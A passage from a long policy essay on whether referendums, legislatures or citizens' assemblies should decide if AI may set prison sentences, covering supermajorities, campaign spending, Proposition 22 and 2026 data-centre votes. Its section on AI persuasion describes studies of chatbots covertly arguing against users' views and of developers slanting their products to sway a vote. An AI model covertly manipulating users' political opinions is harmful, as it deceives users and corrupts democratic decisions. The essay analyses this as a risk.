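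The amendment needs two-thirds of each house to reach the ballot, which is 54 of the 80 members of the Assembly and 27 of the 40 senators. A simple majority of voters must then approve it. Krell chose an amendment over an ordinary bill because it has to go to the voters, which she hopes will get them talking about the role of AI in society. She also thinks a rule about how the state governs belongs in its constitution. Another good reason to use an amendment is that legislators could repeal an ordinary statute restricting their own use of AI as soon as it became inconvenient.

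Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warns that a rule like this must be precise about which people it covers and what they may not use. Krell has not explained how anyone would establish that AI had replaced human judgment. It's unclear who made the decision if a legislator asks a chatbot for a bill, changes two words and votes for it, or if a judge signs whatever sentence the software drafts. Legislators also routinely introduce bills that their staff or lobbyists wrote, so voting for someone else's text doesn't by itself show that they gave up the decision.

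Imprecise wording could be especially harmful here, because anyone who disliked a law could try to overturn it by claiming that a machine had written it. An AI developer could use that argument against a law that regulates AI. The legislature can still make the wording more precise before it votes, but correcting a mistake after the referendum would take another two-thirds vote and another referendum.

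### Do voters have a better claim to decide?

John Locke argued in 1689 that a legislature cannot hand its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people only delegated that power to it. On this view, legislators who let a machine make laws in their place give away power that isn't theirs, and only the people can allow it. This is a strong argument for putting Krell's amendment to the voters.

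This argument is weaker for a referendum on AI prison sentences. Legislatures have often created new courts and tribunals without asking voters, so they seem entitled to decide who hands down sentences. A defender of referendums can reply that these courts all had human members, who could answer for what they did. If the non-delegable core that Engin and colleagues describe exists, then removing human judges changes the relationship between citizens and the state far more than adding another tribunal does.

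Voters also have a good claim to decide when legislators have a stake in the result. On the day of the Zurich vote, voters in the canton of Graubünden abolished lifelong pensions for former ministers, with 65% in favour. Their parliament had opposed this by 90 votes to 24. The conflict of interest over AI sentencing is less blatant, but legislators must fund judges, and few of them expect to be defendants.

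A referendum need not bind later voters as tightly as a two-thirds rule does. If voters can launch initiatives, a simple majority can add a ban in 2027 and another can lift it in 2040. That answers much of Waldron's objection, though collecting the signatures would still take time and money.

### What voters can't do, and who doesn't vote

A legislature can rewrite a proposal, but voters can only accept or reject it. Someone who wanted AI to sentence people for unpaid fines but not for assault might have no way to vote for that. Zurich reduces this problem by letting people vote yes or no on both an initiative and a counter-proposal, and asking which they prefer if both pass. This gives voters more choice, although other people still write the options. On the same day as the vote on digital integrity, Zurich's voters rejected an initiative on affordable housing but approved parliament's alternative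 with 51%.

The risk to minorities is harder to deal with, because many people who stand trial cannot vote. About 70% of prisoners in Switzerland are foreigners, who cannot vote in federal referendums or in most cantons.

Some Swiss municipalities used to decide by popular vote whether individual immigrants could become citizens. After a court ruling in 2003 restricted these votes, many municipalities gave the decision to elected councils. The political scientists Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner found that naturalisation rates then rose by about 60%. Unlike voters, councillors had to give reasons for a rejection, and a court could check those reasons.

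This is good evidence against letting voters judge individuals, but a rule about who sentences defendants applies to everyone. In California, Zoltan Hajnal, Elisabeth Gerber and Hugh Louch found that Black, Latino and Asian American voters were on the winning side of ballot measures almost as often as white voters, though Latinos did much worse on measures that targeted minorities. A ban on AI sentencing would not openly target anyone, and it isn't obvious whether passing or rejecting it would hurt minorities more.

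Voters may also know very little about how sentencing software works. They can partly make up for this by finding out who supports a proposal. In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated insurance initiatives. The political scientist Arthur Lupia found that voters who knew few of the details, but knew which side the insurance industry was on, voted much like well-informed voters. A voter who distrusts the vendor of sentencing software could use the same shortcut. It would work less well if AI developers disagreed, or if they hid their spending behind groups with harmless names.

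On other facts, voters depend heavily on official information. In 2019 Switzerland's highest court, the Tribunal fédéral, annulled a federal vote on the taxation of married couples because the government had told voters that the tax affected about 80,000 two-earner couples, when the true figure was about 454,000. Such annulments are rare. In *1C_212/2025* (2025), the court held that official information need not cover every detail, and that a vote is void only if a serious flaw could have massively influenced the result. A vote would probably stand even if the government had slightly exaggerated the accuracy of its sentencing software.

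Low turnout raises another doubt, about whether those who vote can speak for the rest. In Neuchâtel, only about 26% of the electorate voted for the amendment. One reply is that everyone else had the chance to vote, and that few people abstain every time. Pascal Sciarini and colleagues found in Geneva's official records that most citizens vote in some ballots and miss others. This is fairly reassuring when nine in ten voters agree. But if 51% had voted yes on the same turnout, fewer than 15% of the electorate would have changed the constitution.

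### Quorums, double majorities and Florida's 60% rule

Some countries guard against this with a turnout quorum, which makes a referendum valid only if enough people vote. But a quorum can let the smaller side win by not voting. Suppose that 45% of the electorate want to lift the ban on AI prison sentences, 30% want to keep it, and turnout must exceed 50%. If both groups vote, turnout is 75% and the ban is lifted, but if the 30% stay at home, turnout is 45% and the ban stays.

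Italy requires a minimum turnout for referendums that repeal laws, so opponents of a repeal often urge people not to vote. In June 2025 five proposals failed because only about 30% of the electorate took part. Urging people to stay home also weakens the secrecy of the ballot, because neighbours can guess how anyone seen at the polling station voted.

An approval quorum avoids this by requiring that a minimum share of the whole electorate vote yes. Opponents then gain nothing by staying at home, but the rule in effect counts everyone who doesn't vote as an opponent. In 1939 about 92% of Danish voters approved a new constitution, but it failed because they made up 44.5% of the electorate and needed 45%. Denmark has since lowered the requirement to 40%, which Neuchâtel's amendment would still have missed by a wide margin.

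Switzerland has no turnout quorum for federal votes, but an amendment to the federal constitution needs a double majority, meaning more than half of the national vote and a majority of the vote in more than half of the cantons. Six of the smaller cantons count as half a canton each. In November 2020 an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for human-rights abuses abroad failed because it won only 8½ of the 23 cantonal votes, despite winning 50.7% of the national vote.

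The rule protects the small cantons from the large cities by making one vote in the smallest canton worth about 40 votes in Zurich. That may be sensible when an amendment would take powers from the cantons, but it is hard to see why a defendant's right to a human judge should depend on where supporters of that right live. The cantonal votes on digital integrity needed only a simple majority.

Florida requires 60% of the vote to amend its constitution. Voters adopted this rule in 2006 with 57.8% in favour, less than the rule itself requires. Returning to a simple majority would now take 60%. Under the principle of symmetry that Rappaport and McGinnis defend, a measure that passed with 57.8% should not be able to set a 60% threshold for its own repeal. In November 2024 an amendment to protect abortion rights failed with 57.2% of the vote.

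## Can money or AI persuasion win a referendum?

A company that wants to lift the ban on AI deciding prison sentences by referendum has to win over millions of voters rather than a few dozen legislators. It can't legally pay them for their votes, but it can spend as much as it likes on persuading them, at least in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that states may not stop companies from spending money on ballot measures.

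### Does campaign money change results?

For a long time, most researchers thought that business money could defeat a ballot measure but not pass one. The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber made the best-known case for this in *The Populist Paradox* (1999), using campaign-finance records for 168 measures in eight US states. She compared economic groups, such as companies and trade associations, with citizen groups that have many individual members, and found that economic groups could often block measures they disliked but struggled to pass their own. Passing a law takes a majority who want it, and a company has money but few members to canvass voters. Opponents only have to create doubt, because many people who are unsure vote no.

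If Gerber is right, a vendor of sentencing software would find it hard to use a referendum to remove an existing ban from the reserved list, but it could probably stop voters from adding one.

Stratmann (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Money in Ballot Measure Campaigns*, challenged earlier research that found little sign that spending helped measures pass. Campaigns decide how much to spend after looking at the polls, which can hide the effect of the spending. Suppose $10 million of advertising always adds three percentage points. A sponsor whose measure starts with 58% support saves the money and wins anyway. Another, whose measure starts with 46%, spends the $10 million, reaches 49% and loses. Anyone who compared the two measures would conclude that spending hurts. Campaigns also generally spend more on close races, since they gain little by raising support from 70% to 73%.

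Researchers have tried several ways round this:

- Stratmann (2006), in *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition*, studied television advertising on Californian measures from 2000 to 2004. Some parts of the state saw far more ads about a measure than others did, so he could compare areas within the same vote, where the measure's overall popularity is the same for all of them. Ads in favour worked at least as well as ads against. A weakness is that campaigns may buy more ads where they expect voters to be persuadable.
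- John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser (2011), in *Financing Direct Democracy*, covered Californian measures from 1976 to 2004. They used instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate the part of spending that has nothing to do with a measure's chances. They also checked how support changed after early polls. Both analyses showed that spending in favour substantially raised the chance of passing and that spending against lowered it.
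- Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton (2015), in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, ran an experiment in Oregon in 2008. A political committee posted its voting advice to households in randomly chosen precincts. The advice changed votes in both directions, and the results suggest that two measures would have passed without the campaign against them.

The Oregon experiment is the most convincing of these, because the polls couldn't influence which precincts got the mail. Gerber's claim that business is better at blocking measures than at passing them may still be true, but the reason would be that companies tend to propose unpopular measures, not that money for "yes" is wasted.

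Each ad has a small effect. Comparisons of neighbouring counties suggest that 1,000 more ads for one side widen its lead by about one percentage point. At that rate, a campaign losing by 52% to 48% would need roughly 4,000 more ads than its opponents in each area to tie. A large company could afford that, but the same number of extra ads would do little for a proposal that 70% of voters dislike.

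Ballot measures also seem easier to influence than general elections. Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that campaigning has no effect, on average, on which candidate people choose in a US general election. It had more effect in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels gave voters little guidance. Party labels would also give little guidance on a question about AI sentencing that split both parties.

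New America's *The Economics of Direct Democracy* concludes that money has the most influence on which measures reach the ballot and doesn't reliably decide the results. Most of the evidence is American, and much of it is from California. In Europe, governments write more of the questions and campaign on them, so private money may have less influence there.

### Proposition 22

The clearest case of an industry winning a popular vote is California's Proposition 22. In 2019 the state legislature passed a law that made most ride-hailing and delivery drivers employees, entitled to the minimum wage, sick pay and unemployment insurance. Five companies responded with an initiative to make the drivers independent contractors with a narrower set of benefits, such as guaranteed minimum pay for time spent on a job.

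Uber gave about $59 million to the campaign, DoorDash $52 million, Lyft $49 million, Instacart $32 million and Postmates $13 million. Together they gave about $205 million, more than two and a half times what AI super PACs spent on congressional races in 2026. Opponents, mostly trade unions, raised about $20 million. The companies also campaigned through their own apps, and Uber and Lyft warned that they might suspend their services in California if they had to employ their drivers.

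In September 2020, a University of California, Berkeley poll found 39% of voters in favour, 36% against and the rest undecided. One would expect spending to matter most in a race like this. The measure passed in November with 58.6%, at a cost of about $21 per yes vote. Money probably wasn't the only reason it passed, since many voters used the apps and few drove for them.

Spending on this scale can also fail. In 2010 the Californian electricity company PG&E spent about $46 million on Proposition 16, which would have required a city or county to win the approval of two-thirds of local voters before setting up a rival public supplier. Opponents had roughly $100,000, but the measure lost with about 47% of the vote. Voters may have found it easier to see what PG&E stood to gain, and the proposal offered its customers no benefit comparable to cheap rides.

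Proposition 22 also requires seven-eighths of each house of the legislature to approve any amendment, which means 70 of 80 Assembly members and 35 of 40 senators. By the vote-buying calculation for legislatures, a union that wanted to change the law would have to spend about 14 times what the companies would spend to stop it, compared with about 4 times under a simple majority.

Even seven-eighths of both houses can't repeal it, because any amendment must be consistent with the measure's purpose and further it. The law is still slightly easier to change than it would be under California's usual rule for initiatives, which requires a popular vote for any amendment. The companies are protected mainly because repeal takes another referendum, in which they could spend another $205 million. The clause also breaks Rappaport and McGinnis's principle of symmetry.

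Drivers and a union challenged the law in court. A trial judge struck it down in August 2021, but an appeal court restored most of it in March 2023, and the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in July 2024. The appeal court did remove a definition that classed any law letting drivers bargain collectively as an "amendment", which would have required a seven-eighths vote. In 2025 the legislature passed an ordinary statute giving ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise, as part of a deal that also cut the companies' insurance costs.

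A vendor of sentencing software could copy most of this. It might sponsor an initiative that lets AI impose sentences of under a year and allows only amendments that "further the purpose of consistent automated sentencing". If the system was later found to treat some defendants unfairly, the legislature might be unable to suspend it without another popular vote. A jurisdiction that uses initiatives to change its reserved list could avoid this by fixing the amendment rule in its constitution, so that sponsors cannot write their own.

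### Bargaining before the vote

Companies can also influence a measure by negotiating with its sponsors. In 2018 the property developer Alastair Mactaggart had collected enough signatures to put a privacy law on California's ballot, and technology companies were preparing to fight it. He withdrew it once the legislature had passed a similar law. The companies disliked that law too, but the legislature could amend it by simple majority, whereas amending the initiative would have required a large supermajority.

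In October 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, filed a California ballot initiative to restrict chatbots for minors. OpenAI filed a rival initiative in December. In January 2026 the two agreed on a joint text, and OpenAI committed $10 million to it. Some other child-safety campaigners thought the compromise was too weak.

A developer who helps draft a measure may spot clauses that wouldn't work. But joint drafting also removes the opponent best able to pay for a campaign telling voters what is wrong with the text. If a civil-liberties group and a developer agreed on a measure that banned AI from deciding long prison sentences but allowed it to decide short ones, voters might never hear a well-funded argument for banning both.

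### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the computing sites that AI depends on, according to the CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. Ohio held 21 of the votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, cites another count of 45 measures, of which the industry also won only one.

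The measures varied. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Janesville, Wisconsin, now needs voters' approval for any development worth more than $450 million on the site of a former General Motors plant. Business groups campaigned against that measure, but it won 62.82% of the vote (Schulz, 2026, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*). In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% opposed data centres in an advisory vote (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*). More than half of the measures came from citizens rather than officials (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

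These votes are poor evidence that the technology industry can't win a referendum with money. Journalists have named some of the people who paid for the local campaigns but have rarely reported how much they spent. Much of the political advertising about data centres was also against the industry. By September, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on ads that mentioned data centres in races for governor and Congress, according to MPR News (2026), and both parties mostly used the ads to complain about tax breaks and electricity bills.

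Some data centre developers have offered money directly to residents. NorthPoint proposed $10,000 each in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, where residents compared the offer to a bribe. In De Soto, Kansas, another developer planned credits of up to $1,000 per household (Ledonne, 2026, *De Soto data center plans to offer $1,000 to households*). Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) describes a poll of 2,500 registered voters in which a majority said they would refuse any sum to have a data centre nearby. Among those who would accept, the median price was about $10,000. People may accept less in practice than they tell a pollster, but the answers suggest that many don't regard their consent as something to sell.

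The industry's one win came in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where 325 of 430 voters rejected new checks on large industrial projects. The checks included an independent review, a public hearing and written findings. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that they would not have applied to the data centre Applied Digital is already building there, and that the mayor, Blake Hankey, denied the vote was simply about data centres. Rogelberg reports that Hankey had signed a confidentiality agreement with the company in July 2025, the month before residents learned of the project.

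The regional chamber of commerce and a group of residents paid for leaflets against the measure, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Michael Swartz, one of the measure's sponsors, complained that a rewritten ballot summary made the proposal sound more burdensome, and said he would probably have voted no himself if he had read only the summary. Posting a leaflet to every home in Harwood can't have cost much, so if the campaign decided the result, trust in local leaders and the summary's wording probably mattered more than the budget.

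The record of 40 losses also leaves out votes that never took place. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* includes two examples. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled in March 2026 that residents could not force a referendum on tax breaks for a data centre. In Mason, Michigan, petitioners collected signatures against the city's data-centre rules because they thought them too weak, and the council repealed the rules instead of holding a vote. The mayor said the council could pass them again at its next meeting. For a company that expects to lose, keeping a question off the ballot is usually cheaper than a campaign.

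A statewide vote on prison sentences set by AI would differ from votes on data centres in who could be harmed. People who live near a data centre expect noise and higher electricity bills, and nearly all the adults among them can vote. Bad AI sentencing would mostly harm defendants, a small group with few votes, while any savings would go to taxpayers in general. In that respect, it would be more like the vote on Proposition 22, where most voters were customers and few were drivers.

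Statewide measures also need far more signatures than local ones. To challenge a rezoning in Wilmington, Ohio, opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures, which volunteers can collect in a few weekends. A proposed statewide ban on large data centres in Ohio needed 413,487. A civil-liberties group that wanted to reserve sentencing for humans by initiative would therefore need a great deal of money or an unusually large number of volunteers to get its proposal on the ballot.

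### What AI persuasion adds

Kertscher (2026) reports in *Manufactured consent* that a political operative approached at least one writer about posting social media comments in favour of a data centre for OpenAI in Port Washington, Wisconsin. AI can now write such comments for almost nothing. It can also answer each voter's objections, which leaflets and television ads can't do.

AI is very good at persuading people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are especially good evidence because people sometimes tell a researcher they have changed their minds to be polite, but they seldom give away money for that reason.

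Gerber argued that business groups were weak because they had money but lacked people. If AI canvasses better than professionals do, a company can pay for AI in place of the volunteers it lacks. But citizen groups can use the same tools, and they gain more from cheap canvassing because they could never afford professionals. The study therefore implies that skill at arguing will no longer be scarce and that campaigns will compete mainly for voters' time, not that AI favours the richer side.

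A developer could also slant the chatbot people already use every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

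The covert method could do more harm than the comparison suggests, because it could reach everybody who uses the product. Moving every voter by 1 point has about the same effect on the total as moving one voter in 20 by 21 points. Either would have reversed the narrow popular majority for the Swiss initiative on companies' human-rights abuses. But voters don't all use the same chatbot, and a developer caught doing this in a referendum on its own powers would presumably lose far more than 1 point of the vote.

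If both sides in a referendum on AI sentencing openly use equally good chatbots, the effects should roughly cancel out among voters who talk to both. If 10% of voters talk only to the vendor's chatbot and 4% talk only to the civil-liberties group's, the vendor gains 21 points among the extra 6%, or about 1.3 points overall. The result depends on which side gets more people to start a conversation. This is harder in a campaign than in an experiment, because participants in an experiment have agreed to take part, while most voters would close the chat window.

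The gain would also fade. In an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly two-fifths of the effect remained after a month. If the effect faded as quickly in a referendum campaign, conversations in the last week before the vote would influence the result far more than earlier ones, and the other side would have little time to reply.

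In the same study, across 19 models and 707 political issues, the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. Two evenly matched campaigns using these methods might not change the result, but might still leave voters believing more false things about how judges and machines sentence people.

Ballot measures may be unusually exposed to persuasion, because voters often have weak opinions about them. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots talked to people about elections in three countries and about a Massachusetts measure to legalise psychedelics. The conversations had large effects on support for the measure. About 57% of voters rejected it in the actual 2024 vote.

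AI developers would have an audience that money can't easily buy. Uber could put its case to passengers while they waited for a car, and a developer whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users could invite them to ask it about the referendum. Making chatbots disclose when they are campaigning and for whom would not be enough to limit this advantage. It would catch covert persuasion, which moved opinion by 1 point, but the persuasion was already open in the conversation that moved it by 21. The law would have to stop developers from campaigning through their own products in votes on the reserved list, or make them offer the other side's chatbot in the same place. In the United States, either rule would probably be challenged under the same free-speech principles that let companies spend freely on ballot measures.

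## What can a citizens' assembly contribute?

Most voters in a referendum on AI sentencing would spend at most an evening on the question. In a citizens' assembly, a small group spends several days on it. The members are chosen by lottery, so they should roughly resemble the population. Few people object to asking such a group for advice, but they disagree about whether its verdict should bind everyone else.

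### How an assembly would handle the ban

Suppose a parliament asks an assembly whether to lift the ban on AI setting prison sentences. The organisers could copy much of their method from a 2025 assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, which the technical university EPFL convened with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each step.

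1. **Invitations.** The organisers write to a random sample of residents. The Swiss sent 7,000 letters. They got 734 replies, and 177 of those people offered to give up four days.
2. **Selection.** A computer draws the members from the volunteers, with better odds for people from groups that are short of volunteers. About 49% of the Swiss volunteers had a degree, compared with 44% of everyone who replied. The weighted draw brought this down to 37.5% of the 40 members.
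3. **Evidence.** Members question people who disagree with one another. On prison sentences, these might include the software's vendor, a defence lawyer, a judge with a backlog, a statistician who has tested the system for bias, and a former prisoner.
4. **Discussion.** Members talk in small groups, with facilitators who stop the most confident from doing all the talking.
5. **Drafting.** Members write their own proposals. The Swiss members reduced eight groups of issues to five, then wrote 20 proposals and edited the wording together on a large screen. Members considering the ban could write an option that nobody had offered them, such as letting AI set short sentences if the defendant may always choose a judge instead.
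6. **Vote.** Members vote on the final text, preferably in secret, and the organisers publish the totals.

Chance can still make a small group unrepresentative. Eight of the 40 Swiss members came from Jura and nine from Vaud, which has more than ten times as many people. If 55% of a country would want to keep the ban after hearing all the evidence, a random group of 40 would produce a majority for lifting it about one time in five. With 150 members, this would happen about one time in ten, and with 1,000 almost never. A vote of 21 to 19 is therefore weak evidence of what the country would think, but 30 to 10 is strong evidence.

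### Why Engaged California is not an assembly

California has a similar-looking programme. In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom opened Engaged California, the state's online forum, to every resident for a discussion of AI. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the most supported themes were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely.

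Because anyone may join an open forum, its participants are the people who heard about it, had time and cared enough. Suppose Californians were evenly split on banning AI from deciding prison sentences, and six in every 1,000 supporters of a ban took part but only two in every 1,000 opponents. The forum would show 75% support. Doubling both rates would double the number of participants without reducing this 25-point error. A developer could also urge its employees to join, which wouldn't work if participants were chosen by lottery.

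An open forum is still useful for finding problems that officials have missed, since a single person with relevant experience can point one out. But because participants choose to take part, the share of them who support a ban doesn't show what Californians think. An assembly has a milder version of this problem, because people can decline the invitation.

### Equal chances and no re-election

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that elections favour people with money, ambition and charm, so most citizens have no realistic chance of making law. A lottery gives everyone the same chance. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) applies the idea to AI and proposes an assembly drawn from all of humanity, independent of governments and AI developers.

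An equal chance of being selected can still be very small. If a country of five million adults held one assembly of 150 people every year, someone who was eligible for 60 years would have about a one in 550 chance of serving. Landemore's answer is to hold many assemblies and open them to suggestions from everyone else, but nearly everyone would still not be a member of the assembly making any particular decision.

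Her other argument is that diverse groups make better judgements. People with similar training tend to get stuck on the same problems, so a mixed group can do better than a group of the most able individuals. An assembly on AI sentencing would probably include a few people with criminal convictions, who are rare among legislators, and they might ask what happens when the court file is wrong. The argument is strongest when everyone agrees on what counts as a good answer. Diversity can help a group find flaws in the software, but people who agree about all the flaws may still disagree about whether a machine should ever send someone to prison.

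The philosopher Alexander Guerrero goes further in *Lottocracy* (2024), proposing to replace elected legislatures with chambers chosen by lottery, each responsible for one area of policy. In an earlier version of the proposal, each chamber had 300 members serving three-year terms. He argues that voters know too little about what their representatives do to hold them to account, which leaves representatives free to serve whoever funds their campaigns.

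Members of a citizens' assembly don't stand for election, so they don't need campaign money, and the AI super PACs could not have threatened to unseat them. A member who thought that AI judges were fairer could also say so without fearing an advert about freed criminals. But avoiding elections removes only one source of pressure, because a member might still be thinking about their next job.

### Does an assembly ask for blind deference?

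The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes the best-known case against giving assemblies power. Suppose you support the ban, and an assembly that began as divided as the country hears the evidence and votes 60 to 40 to lift it. You didn't hear that evidence, so you don't know whether it would have changed your mind. If the vote is binding, you must obey a decision that you might have opposed even after hearing the evidence.

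Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, calls deference politically blind when you have no reason to expect the other person's decision to match the one you would have reached with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly in this sense. But if you know little about a subject and vote for a party that shares your values, leaving the technical details to it, your deference isn't blind, because you have some reason to expect a match.

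Some of Lafont's critics see no problem with an assembly's power if citizens freely grant it and can take it back. She answers that people could authorise a dictator on the same terms, and that nobody would call the result democracy. The comparison is harsh on an assembly that settles a single question, but she is right that consenting to a procedure gives you no reason to expect its results to match your views.

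A better reply starts from a concession by Lafont. *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* (Goodin 2020) looks for reasonable positions between the two extremes in its title. One example is a citizen who accepts Rae and Taylor's proof that simple majority gives people their way more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that this citizen is not deferring blindly to the majority, because the proof gives them a reason to expect its decisions to match their own views. If so, someone could have a similar reason to trust a random sample, since its majority will usually match the one the whole country would have reached after the same four days.

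An assembly could make that reason stronger by publishing how its members' opinions changed. If 50 members supported the ban on the first day and 35 of them changed their minds, another supporter of the ban learns something about how the evidence might affect people like them. This won't help someone whose values put them in a permanent minority. A person who thinks that only a human may judge another human has no reason to expect to agree with a majority that cares mainly about accuracy.

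Bächtiger and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence* that citizens can use an assembly's recommendation as a shortcut under some conditions. The recommendation should matter more on technical or deadlocked issues, or where politicians have a stake in the result, and more to people who haven't made up their minds. Citizens can accept it if a large majority of the assembly confirms what they already thought, but should look at the assembly's reasons or find another source if the majority contradicts them. This "semi-blind deference" is sensible advice for a voter before a referendum, but it is less useful to someone bound by the assembly's decision, who can't act on the reasons even after reading them.

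### Who answers for the decision?

Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati add an objection about accountability in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024). Voters can punish a legislator who lets AI impose unjust sentences, but assembly members leave office after their vote, so nobody can remove them for it.

The objection that assembly members answer to nobody is awkward for anyone who supports the ban on grounds of accountability. Engin and colleagues want a person to remain answerable whenever the state exercises authority over someone. If an assembly could lift the ban alone, its members could abolish the rule that a person must answer for a prison sentence, without having to answer for that decision themselves.

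Guerrero would reply that elections don't provide much accountability either, and he may be right on this subject, since sentencing software rarely decides an election. Juries are also a respectable precedent, since in many countries they can convict someone of murder without giving reasons. But an assembly that changed the reserved list would be making law, whereas a jury applies existing law in front of a judge, and a higher court can often overturn a conviction.

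Another reply is to pair the assembly with an elected chamber. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) argues against Lafont that if the assembly's bills must also pass an elected house, the public can examine them before they become law. This meets most of the objection about accountability, because the elected members must vote too and can lose their seats. Requiring the elected house's approval also means the assembly can no longer decide alone.

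### What deliberation does to opinions

Researchers have run one controlled experiment close to the prison example. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberative poll held in Norway in 2022. A deliberative poll asks a random sample of people the same questions before and after they discuss an issue. Unlike an assembly, it doesn't produce a joint proposal. In Norway, 118 people discussed using AI to settle refugees, to help people on sick leave return to work and to decide on parole. According to Arnesen's *Enhancing public sector AI*, a control group of 89 discussed carbon capture instead. Both groups read briefing papers beforehand, then spent five hours online talking in small groups and questioning experts.

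The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average support on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI in parole decisions, AI group | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| AI in parole decisions, control group | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| AI in settling refugees, AI group | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| AI in settling refugees, control group | 4.2 | 4.3 |

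Deliberation raised average support for AI in parole by about one point, from slightly against to slightly in favour. Participants also reported knowing more about AI. These results should worry campaigners who expect an assembly to protect the ban on AI prison sentences.

The result has limits. Participants were asked whether the authorities should be open to using AI when deciding on parole, which most people would probably accept more readily than AI deciding alone. The researchers measured opinions at the end of the day, so the change may have faded. Also, 61% of the participants had a higher education, compared with 37% of the people invited.

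Other deliberative polls have produced larger changes. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues at Stanford brought 523 American voters together for a weekend and compared them with a control group of 844. Among the Republican participants, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to stay fell from 79% to 40%. But in an earlier experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, discussion changed views far more on sharing tax revenue between towns, which few people had thought about, than on a local airport, which they had argued over for years. Sentencing software is probably more like tax sharing, at least until the parties start campaigning on it.

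Deliberation may also make Condorcet cycles less likely. In data from several deliberative polls, Christian List and colleagues found that participants' rankings moved closer to fitting a single shared dimension. For AI in sentencing, that dimension might be how much AI to allow. If everyone's rankings fit one dimension, such cycles can't occur.

An assembly would probably start more cautious about AI than a parliament. fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025), from the research project behind the Norwegian poll, summarises surveys of 4,206 citizens and 1,898 elected representatives in which the representatives were more positive than the citizens about AI in public services. In Britain, Nesta, an innovation charity, found that the public supports AI in healthcare but opposes it in criminal justice. If discussion makes assembly members more favourable, as it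 did in Norway, it is hard to guess whether the assembly or the parliament would end up more willing to lift the ban.

### Does everyone else accept the verdict?

Most people hardly notice a citizens' assembly. Bächtiger and Goldberg note that even after prominent assemblies, people who didn't take part often know only that one happened and perhaps roughly what it recommended. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests that media coverage of the members' reasons could spread their arguments more widely, but journalists would have to find four days of polite discussion newsworthy.

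Acceptance also depends on what the government does with the recommendations. In a survey experiment with 3,102 Belgians, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere described decisions that politicians had made with or without a citizens' panel. Political support was higher with a panel than without one if the government adopted all the panel's recommendations, but lower if it ignored them.

Support among assembly members also doesn't guarantee public support. In British Columbia, 146 of the assembly's 153 voting members backed a new electoral system after spending most of a year on the subject. It won 57.7% of the vote in a 2005 referendum and 39% in a second referendum in 2009.

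### What recent panels have said about AI

Panels of randomly selected people discussed AI in several European countries in 2025 and 2026, but they mostly produced principles rather than lists of uses to forbid. The Swiss assembly came closest to the idea behind a reserved list. Its members opposed letting AI make decisions for them and wanted limits on how far AI systems can decide by themselves. But they put this in the preamble, and none of their 20 proposals names a decision that AI may not make. The proposals include a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit ethical standards. The EPFL AI Center published no vote totals and has promised only to publicise the results and look for ways to use them in later debates.

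The members also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the beginning. People can therefore come to view AI more favourably and still want to keep decisions for themselves, which is a reason not to read the Norwegian result as support for letting machines decide alone.

The Norwegian Board of Technology, a public advisory body, asked 26 randomly selected people about three invented services, including an AI psychologist and a system that predicts which young people need help. Its *Citizen Workshop*, published in June 2025, lists their eight pieces of advice. They said that AI can supplement professionals but not always replace them, and that the authorities should be careful with predictions and start where the consequences are small. Following that advice would mean using AI for prison sentences very late, if at all.

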